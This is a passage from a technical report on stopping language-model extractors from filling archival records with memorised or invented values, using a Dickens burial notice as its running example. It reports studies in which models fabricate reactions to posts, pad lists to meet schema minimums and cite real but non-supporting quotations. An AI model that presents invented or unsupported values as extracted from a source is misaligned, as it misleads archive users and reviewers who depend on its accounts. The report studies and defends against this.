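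According to Greve and Sablica, many models can recognise a call by the chip maker AMD from a mention of "Financial Analyst Day" on 6 May in New York. The Dickens notice would be at least as easy to recognise with his name hidden, because a novelist's death on the Thursday before 14 June 1870 fits few people other than Dickens.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows isn't a reliable test either. Greve and Sablica cite a 2024 study by Sarkar and Vafa in which instructions to use only information up to a certain date did not completely remove look-ahead bias. Gao and colleagues cite later work in which neither masking nor such instructions prevented recall. The models that Jeripity Venkata told to use only the document nearly always did so, but in that study the document stated an answer, which it doesn't for a forecast or a blank birthplace field.

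### Facts the model can't have learned

If a model can't have learned a fact, any value it returns must come from the text or from a guess. Documents from after the training cutoff, unpublished archives and invented documents are useful for this reason. A tester can run the same extractor on these and on documents about famous people. If it fills in birthplaces missing from the text about equally often in both groups, it probably guesses regardless of the subject. If it does so far more often for the famous people, memory is the more likely explanation.

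Testing whether a model read a value or remembered it requires facts that are new to the model, and a new document may contain old ones. An obituary published last week may be about an actor whose birthplace the model learned years ago, and an unpublished letter may mention Dickens, about whom the model has also learned. Levchenko's transcriptions of Russian books were unpublished, so models could not have memorised them, but they could still have learned about the people and places in the books from other sources.

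Invented documents avoid most of this problem. *NeoQA* (2025) used a language model to write fictional news events and checked the names in them against Wikipedia. If a name had a match, the model proposed new ones until it found one without a match. Some of these names may still belong to real people, since most people have no Wikipedia article, but a model is unlikely to know anything about them. For archives, invented modern news is a poor substitute for historical documents such as a damaged burial notice from 1870.

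Documents that were unseen by one model may not be unseen by later ones, which may train on an archive's transcriptions once they are published online. Holding back a few hundred transcribed pages would preserve a control, as long as nobody has published the same facts elsewhere.

### Obscure names in an archive

Replacing names in historical documents is hard because the new names can clash with the rest of the text. A schoolmaster called Kevin would be odd in an English burial notice of 1870, and "the Earl of Higgins" would sound wrong in place of "the Earl of Derby". If a Portuguese town replaces a Welsh village, the sermon in Welsh no longer makes sense. Such clashes may cause extraction errors that have nothing to do with memory. They may also make the model less likely to adopt the new name, as Jeripity Venkata suggested for older experiments, and the test would then show more leakage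 than the original documents would produce.

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tested whether models can see through mock politeness in fictional scenes, and renamed the characters to check whether familiar names affected the answers. It carefully replaced names, aliases and titles that contained a name, but kept everyone's rank and relationships. It also excluded 17 questions that depended on a name or couldn't be resolved, and tested two separate sets of new names. Four of the five models still lost between 3.54 and 9.74 points on average. Because the right answers kept their meaning, the drop shows that the models were sensitive to names, but not that they returned remembered answers.

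An archive could take replacement names from the same parish register so that they fit the period and region. Relatives' names would have to change together. The tester would also have to find every misread version of a name, such as "Pclling", because an extractor that returns the original name may have read it from a version left in the text. This takes time, and Tighidet and colleagues estimate that preparing each Wikipedia introduction took about two hours, even though a language model wrote the first draft.

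For obscure people, even a perfect replacement may reveal very little. The model has no memory of Josiah Pelling, so swapping him for another unknown schoolmaster can't remove one. If the text gives no birthplace and the model fills in "London" both times, it is probably guessing from the kind of document. If "London" becomes "Cardiff" when Pelling becomes Llewellyn, the model still may not be recalling a fact, since the surname alone suggests Wales.

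A random sample from an archive can make leakage look negligible. Suppose a sample of 200 notices includes only four people about whom the model has memorized facts. If it leaks a birthplace for all four, the overall rate is only 2%, even though the model leaked in every record where it could. Closed-book queries can help find such people beforehand, so that the tester can report their results separately.

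## Which safeguards keep an extractor to its source?

Tests like these measure leakage, but an archive also has to keep unsupported values out of its records. It can start by changing the prompt and the schema, which takes very little work, and then check each value against the source text. Changing the model itself takes much more work.

### Room for null

When told to use only the document, the five models that Jeripity Venkata tested nearly always followed the facts stated in it. Leaving a field blank also requires a schema that accepts null.

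*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how much this matters with constructed social media posts. Each post showed the number of likes and replies, but not the text of the replies. Thirteen models had to report what people thought of the post, which nothing in the input revealed. They answered in prose, in a schema that accepted null or "insufficient evidence", or in a schema that required a value in every field. The table gives the share of answers that described a reaction anyway.

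| Model | Prose | Null accepted | Value required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Six other small models | 82–100% | 100% | 100% |

The strict schema itself partly determined the results in the last column. It included a closed list of sentiments, so a model could avoid inventing one only by breaking the format. Haiku broke the format every time and Opus did so in 39 of 53 attempts, which would stop most software from reading the output.

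The middle column is more useful to an archive. Allowing null solved the problem for GPT-5.5 but didn't help most of the small models that an archive might run on its own computers. Gemma 4 26B used the option 40% of the time, so Usman's statement that all nine small models ignored it is slightly too strong. Five small models still invented a reaction in every trial even when software enforced the schema and null was one of the permitted tokens.

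The models guessed these values, because no model can have memorised reactions to a constructed post. A famous name might make a model even less likely to return null. Results also varied with the subject. Sonnet invented reactions to 90% of the posts, but never invented a customer's complaint when given a support ticket for an untranscribed call. An archive therefore can't rely on a published rate of invented values and should test its own schema on documents with known gaps.

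Whether a model invents a value also depends on the type of field. On the support tickets, when a value was required, GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment from the closed list in all 20 trials but never invented a customer quotation. It wrote "no quote available" in that field instead. A model can't give that kind of answer in a closed-list field, so those fields most need a null option.

Telling a model not to infer may not help if the schema requires a value. When models answered in prose, telling them not to infer sentiment reduced invented reactions from 39% to 4%. When the schema required a value, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, though each model had only ten trials.

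Requiring a minimum number of entries causes similar trouble. Paudel (2026) found in *Padding to k* that models pad a list when the document can't meet the schema's minimum. In one example, a model asked to list the requests in a message padded its list with a remark that the accounting group "realizes that this is a guess on your part". About half of the padded outputs passed a check that every entry occurred in the source.

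When a list is too short, many programs send the error message back to the model and ask again. With Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the share of padded outputs from 10% to 69%. The retry prompts the model to add items, even though the shorter list may have been correct.

A schema can also separate different kinds of value. For Dickens's date of death, one field would hold the source's wording, "Thursday last", another the normalised date, 9 June 1870, and a third the status "inferred". With only one date field, a user can't tell whether the model copied the date, calculated it or remembered it. Separate fields make the output easier to check, but users still need to check it because the model can assign the wrong status.

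### A quotation for every value

If the model must supply a passage for each value, a program can check whether the passage exists:

1. The model returns each value with a passage copied from the source text, or null with no passage.
2. The program makes trivial differences uniform in both texts, such as curly and straight quotation marks or extra spaces.
3. It searches the source text for the passage and records the position.
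4. It rejects any value whose passage it can't find.
5. A person or another model judges whether the passage supports the value in that field.

The first four steps are easy to run and reliable, but they miss some errors that the fifth has to catch. The table applies the steps to possible outputs for the Dickens notice.

| Field and value | Passage supplied | Passage in the notice? | Value in the passage? | Supported? |
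|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace: Portsmouth | "born at Portsmouth" | No | Yes | No |
| Birthplace: Portsmouth | "Charles Dickens, novelist" | Yes | No | No |
| Date of death: 14 June 1870 | "Tuesday, 14 June 1870" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Date of death: 9 June 1870 | "who died on Thursday last" | Yes | No | Yes |

The search for the passage catches only the first row. Also requiring the value to appear in the passage would catch the second, but would still accept the burial date as the date of death and reject the correct inference.

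The details of the matching rule also matter. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) accepts a quotation only if it is one continuous passage of at least two words and eight characters. The minimum stops a model from offering a single common word as evidence. The paper also requires a separate quotation for each input to a numerical comparison. Under this rule, an extractor giving the date of death would have to quote both "who died on Thursday last" and the date of the notice.

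*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a paper on clinical claims, also accepts quotations with an ellipsis if the pieces occur in the text in the right order. It ignores pieces shorter than ten characters and requires at least two that are long enough. On a page with both burial notices, "Charles Dickens … schoolmaster" would pass this test but wrongly describe the novelist as a schoolmaster. An archive that accepts ellipses should therefore require all the pieces to come from the same notice.

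### Quotations that exist but don't support the value

*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) used string matching to check 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals, and found 90.12% of them word for word in the source. More than a third of the remaining 9.88% came from a single trait whose evidence was in a different part of the database from the one searched, so not all of the unmatched quotations were invented. The paper also points out that 90.12% is not the share of values that the source supports.

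*VERDICT*, a 2026 study, extracted data from chemistry articles and looked for each number in the article it came from. Of 235 numbers, 216 appeared there, and another 15 appeared there but had been put in the wrong field. The paper counts both groups as traceable (98.3%) and reports no unsupported numbers, but the 15 misplaced numbers (6.4%) are unsupported by this report's definition.

Court judgments provide a good test because they cite laws and earlier cases by number. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used DeepSeek V3 to divide 328,605 Italian tax judgments into legal issues and list the citations relevant to each. A program then looked for every citation in the judgment, in up to three ways:

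- It compared the text after removing spaces, punctuation and capital letters.
- It converted citations in both texts to standard identifiers and compared those.
- It looked for the citation's number, then for its year within 100 characters of that number.

General legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number. For these, the program required both a match in the text and an entry on a list of 182 principles that two experts had compiled.

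The experts checked the result on 50 judgments. They classed 31 of the 264 unfiltered citations (11.7%) as hallucinated. The filter removed 29 of these and 7 valid citations, which left 2 hallucinated citations among 228 (0.9%). Both had a number and year that matched something in the judgment but named the wrong court. With so few judgments, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining rate is 0 to 2.3%.

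The original 11.7% (31 of 264 citations) combines two kinds of error. In 12 of the 31, the words were in the judgment but did not name a legal principle. Only the other 19, or 7.2% of all citations, were absent from the judgment. Checking against the list of principles caught mislabelled text that a search of the judgment alone would have accepted.

Even after filtering, only 73–74% of the citations matched those the experts considered relevant to the issue. Most of the others were in the judgment, but the court had not relied on them to decide that issue. The filter therefore removed most of the invented citations but did little to exclude real ones that did not support the court's decision on the issue. An archive would face the same problem if its extractor attached a real date to the wrong person.

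A person can judge directly whether the source supports an extracted value. *A General Pipeline for Digesting Scientific Literature* (2026) describes a check in which the reviewer first finds the passage and then decides whether it establishes the value. The reviewer marked one value "ambiguous" because it was apparently an average of 48 table entries, and the source paper did not state that average. Labeling the value "inferred" and attaching the calculation would have resolved the ambiguity.

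*TASCopilot* (2026), an assistant for physicists who study materials with neutrons, also relies on people to judge whether the source supports each extracted fact. Its developers revised the prompt to require an exact quotation for every fact and to mark any fact without one as ambiguous. A coauthor then reviewed 60 extracted records and found no wrong or unsupported values, which is still compatible with a true error rate of about 5%.

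### When recognition errors break the match

In one of the 60 records, the value was right but text recognition had turned the decimal point in the quoted passage into a colon. Historical transcriptions contain many more such errors. If a transcription has "A. C. MATTEE.SON" and the model quotes "A. C. Matteson", an exact search fails and the archive loses a correct name. Such losses would be most common on badly printed pages and among names that recognition software often misreads.

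Normalised values fail in the same way. In *VERDICT*, 81.4% of the extracted chemical compound names appeared verbatim in the article. Most of the others were standard forms or expanded abbreviations, so rejecting them all would have discarded many good values.

Looser matching recovers such values but accepts more errors. Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026) describe a database of solar cells in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*. They search each paper for every number extracted from it and remove any they can't find. An efficiency of 21.3% passes if the paper contains "21.3", "0.213" or the rounded "21%". An invented 21.3% would also pass if the paper mentions 21% for any reason.

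A loose match could accept "Pilling" for "Pelling", so for names it is safer to use approximate matching only to find the passage. The program then copies the characters at that position from the transcription and keeps the model's spelling in a separate field for corrections.

Shabih and colleagues also check whether extracted values are consistent with each other, which doesn't depend on matching. A solar cell's efficiency can be calculated from its current, voltage and a third measured quantity, so their program discards entries in which the four values are inconsistent. An archive could similarly check that a burial doesn't precede the death and that 14 June 1870 was a Tuesday. Such checks can catch misread digits and facts combined from different people, but not a "Portsmouth" supplied from memory, because it is true and therefore consistent with the other facts about Dickens.

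### Checks by another model

*Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs*, published in October 2026, adds an automated check of meaning. GPT-5.4 reads datasheets for electronic components in pieces and extracts their properties, such as a sensor's supply voltage. Each property keeps a link to the piece it came from, and a language model judges whether that piece supports it. The score is:

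Faithfulness = supported properties / all extracted properties

On 20 datasheets, the method scored 98.8%, compared with 76.1% when GPT-5.4 processed each datasheet in a single request, but the two were scored differently. To score the method, the judge was given a whole piece of the datasheet, which could include a complete table. In the single-request test, GPT-5.4 had to supply an exact quotation for each property, and any property whose quotation failed a string match counted as unsupported. Some of the 22.7-point difference probably comes from this rule, because a correct property with a badly copied quotation would fail the string match but could pass under the method's scoring.

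The formula also does not count anything the extractor missed. The study measures this separately by comparing the two sets of supported properties. The new method fully covered 83.6% of the properties from the single request, while the single request covered 10.5% of those from the new method. So in this case, the higher faithfulness did not come from extracting less.

One part of the design would suit archives well. After extraction, the model issues instructions, for example to merge two duplicate properties, and an ordinary program carries them out on the stored values. Because the model doesn't rewrite the data itself, it can't change a digit while copying a record, though it can still choose the wrong instruction.

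Comparing two extractors can also reveal omissions, which can't be checked against a quotation because there is none. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus read Chinese records of vibration tests on a satellite's solar panels. Each model filled in 76 fields, some of which a program used to calculate how strongly to shake the panels. Before the program could use a value, the system checked its unit, its quotation, whether it was physically plausible, whether the other model agreed, and whether it was consistent with measurement files.

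The checks stopped all 17 errors in the fields that the calculation used, including errors the researchers had inserted. Without them, 16 would have gone through. All 20 sets of extracted values then led to the same decisions as the answer key. This is strong evidence for combining checks, but it comes from a single test campaign, and coding agents helped prepare the answer key. An archive also has no measurement files to compare with a burial notice, although it does have the page image.

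These records show why quotations alone aren't enough. They give 65 g as the limit for the panels' response but state no threshold for stopping the test. A model could wrongly enter 65 g as the stopping threshold and still cite a genuine quotation containing that number.

Wu and colleagues used internal laboratory records, which the models are unlikely to have memorised. But given a text about Dickens that omits his birthplace, two models may both add Portsmouth from their training data. Suppose each model adds a birthplace this way in 15% of records. If the errors were independent, both models would make them in only about 2% of records (0.15 × 0.15). If both have memorised facts about the same famous people, they could make the same errors in as many as 15% of records, and comparing their outputs would catch none of them.

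A model that checks whether the text supports a value has the same weakness, as Ding and colleagues found with summaries. A possible remedy is to hide the person's name, show the checker only the quotation and the field, and ask what value the passage gives. Given "[name], novelist", the checker would have little reason to answer "Portsmouth". None of these studies tested this, and a detailed passage could still reveal who the person is.

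### Extractors that only mark words

A span-marking extractor can only label words already in the source text, so the archive doesn't need a separate search for a quotation. But the extractor can still attach the wrong label or connect the wrong words.

In materials science, Dunn and colleagues compared systems for linking each material to the impurities that researchers had deliberately added to it. One system labelled the words and then linked every material to every impurity in the same sentence. Its precision was only 0.441, so more than half of its links were wrong even though every word came from the text. Versions of GPT-3 trained for the task had precisions between 0.758 and 0.872. The test had only 77 relevant sentences, and the crude linking rule accounts for part of the difference, but the result shows that a system that cannot invent words can still produce many unsupported values.

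Span-marking also leaves normalisation to a later step. Dunn and colleagues mention that a span-marking system might return "catalyst", "catalysis", "catalyzed" and "catalyzes" as four different uses of platinum. Applied to archival records, it would keep every misread spelling of a surname.

A language model can do similar work if it returns only passages. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system for answering questions about research papers, prompts a model to return exact passages, or an empty list if a document contains no relevant ones. Unlike a true span-marker, the model could still alter a word, so a program has to check them against the document. An archive could store the passages as evidence and do the normalisation separately.

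To extract names from a large collection, a model that marks spans of the source text and was trained on similar documents is a sensible choice, since such models also did well on historical newspapers. For relative dates or relationships spread across several sentences, a generative model whose quotations are checked against the source will usually be more useful.

### Training a model to follow the document

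A deeper change would be to train a model on documents that contradict its memory. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) released 99,094 examples for this purpose in April, under the title *Faithfulness-QA*. They took two existing collections of passages and questions and replaced the names, dates and numbers that served as answers with different ones. In one passage about Lourdes, the Virgin Mary appears to "Kiyomori" instead of Bernadette Soubirous. A model that answers from memory gets the question wrong, so training should reward it for following the passage.

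Ju and colleagues have not yet trained or tested a model on these examples, so the effect is unknown. The examples are also for question answering, not extraction. Each is designed to have an answer in the passage, so they wouldn't train a model to return null. A model trained on them might learn to use a stated birthplace over one it has memorized, but still add "Portsmouth" when the text gives no birthplace.

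The replacements are also sometimes awkward. One passage has the actor David Soul born in "Amritsar, Illinois". In another, the answer marked correct is Sri Lanka, but the altered passage as printed still names the Maldives. Training on such an example would teach a model to give an unsupported answer. The researchers checked 200 examples automatically and found no faults, but all 200 came from the other source collection.

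An archive could adapt the idea by replacing some values in its own transcriptions and deleting others, with null as the correct answer for the deleted ones. The construction program built the whole collection in about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer, so making the examples isn't the main obstacle. The archive would still have to train a model on them and show that the training improved its extraction.

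### Changing the scores while the model writes

Other methods leave the model's weights alone and adjust its scores before it chooses each token. One way to favour the document is to run the model with and without it:

Adjusted score = score with document + α × (score with document − score without document)

α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that for Dickens's birthplace, "Portsmouth" scores 5 with the notice and 5 without it, while null scores 4 with the notice and 1 without it. With α = 1, "Portsmouth" stays at 5 and null rises to 7, so the extractor returns null. These numbers are chosen to show the method at its best. The adjustment would not help if the notice did not make null more likely.

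Karamolegkou and colleagues tried the same principle for transcription, using a comparison with no image, and got mixed results. Ju and colleagues mention another approach, CoCoLex, which makes a model copy from the document as it writes. They consider it limited to answers that appear in the text.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, try to suppress the knowledge that causes this bias in forecasts. They train one small model on material that the large model should forget and another on material it should retain, then use the difference between them:

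Adjusted score = large model's score + α × (retain model's score − forget model's score)

Suppose the large model gives "Portsmouth" a score of 5 and null a score of 4. The forget model, trained on biographies of Dickens, gives "Portsmouth" 6, and the retain model gives it 2. If the two small models score null equally and α is 1, the score for "Portsmouth" falls to 1, while null stays at 4 and now ranks higher.

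The researchers tested the method on company takeovers that Google's Gemma 3 27B had memorised. They asked the model which companies a given buyer might consider acquiring the following year, and the adjustment significantly reduced how often the model named the real target. It also reduced the influence of old performance on the model's choice of airline shares. The model lost little general ability. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 77.94 to 77.58 with the formula above and to 75.09 with a version that blocks the most affected tokens.

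None of these experiments involved extraction, where the method has two likely problems. First, it targets a fact whether or not the document contains that fact. If an obituary states that Dickens was born in Portsmouth, the adjustment could push an extractor away from the correct answer. The small models also receive the obituary as input, which might reduce this effect, but nobody has measured whether it does.

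The second problem, Merchant and Levy report, is that the method can become unstable if the small models expect a different format from the large one, for example after the "1." that begins a list. A JSON record has many points where this could happen. The archive would also have to decide in advance what the model should forget, which is practical for a list of takeovers but not for every famous person who might appear in a newspaper.

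### One burial notice from image to record

For now, an archive can do more with checked quotations and careful review than with these changes to the model. The procedure below applies the safeguards to the Dickens notice.

1. **Check the transcription against the image.** Run two different kinds of recognition system and look at the image wherever they disagree about a name, date or number. Suppose one reads "Tuesday, 11 June 1870" and the other "Tuesday, 14 June 1870". The image shows 14, and the calendar agrees, since 11 June was a Saturday.
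2. **Extract from the transcription alone.** Start a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence the model. Let every field be null, including closed lists, and set no minimum number of entries.
3. **Locate each quotation.** Have a program find the passage, save its position and copy the wording from the transcription. If it finds no match, send the value to a person, since a recognition error may be responsible.
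4. **Assign a status.** Mark a value "stated" if the passage gives it for that person and field, and "inferred" if it follows under the archive's rules. Keep a quotation for every input to an inference, and let a program do calendar arithmetic. If neither status applies, enter null.
5. **Add outside knowledge last.** Save the extracted record first. Then look up further facts in a separate step and put them in their own field, with the biography or database entry they came from.

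The finished record looks like this:

| Field | Value | Quotation | Status | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Charles Dickens | "Charles Dickens, novelist" | stated | Wikidata entry for the novelist |
| Occupation | novelist | "Charles Dickens, novelist" | stated | |
| Date of burial | 14 June 1870 | "Buried this day, Tuesday, 14 June 1870" | stated | |
| Date of death | 9 June 1870 | "Tuesday, 14 June 1870"; "who died on Thursday last" | inferred | |
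| Birthplace | null | none | null | Portsmouth, from a named biography |

People should then review a random sample of records. If they find no errors in a sample of n values, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. An error-free sample of 60 values can therefore rule out rates above about 5%, and one of 300 values rates above about 1%. Errors cluster, so the archive should also draw separate samples of inferred values, nulls and people whom the model can describe without a document. Nulls need their own sample because a missed birthplace has no quotation to draw attention to it.

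Reviewers should work from the page image, since the two recognition systems may both have read "Pelling" as "Pilling". They should also write down their own value before they see the model's, so that they don't accept a value like "Portsmouth" just because it is familiar. When they find an unsupported value, the archive should check the same field in other records before it publishes any of them.
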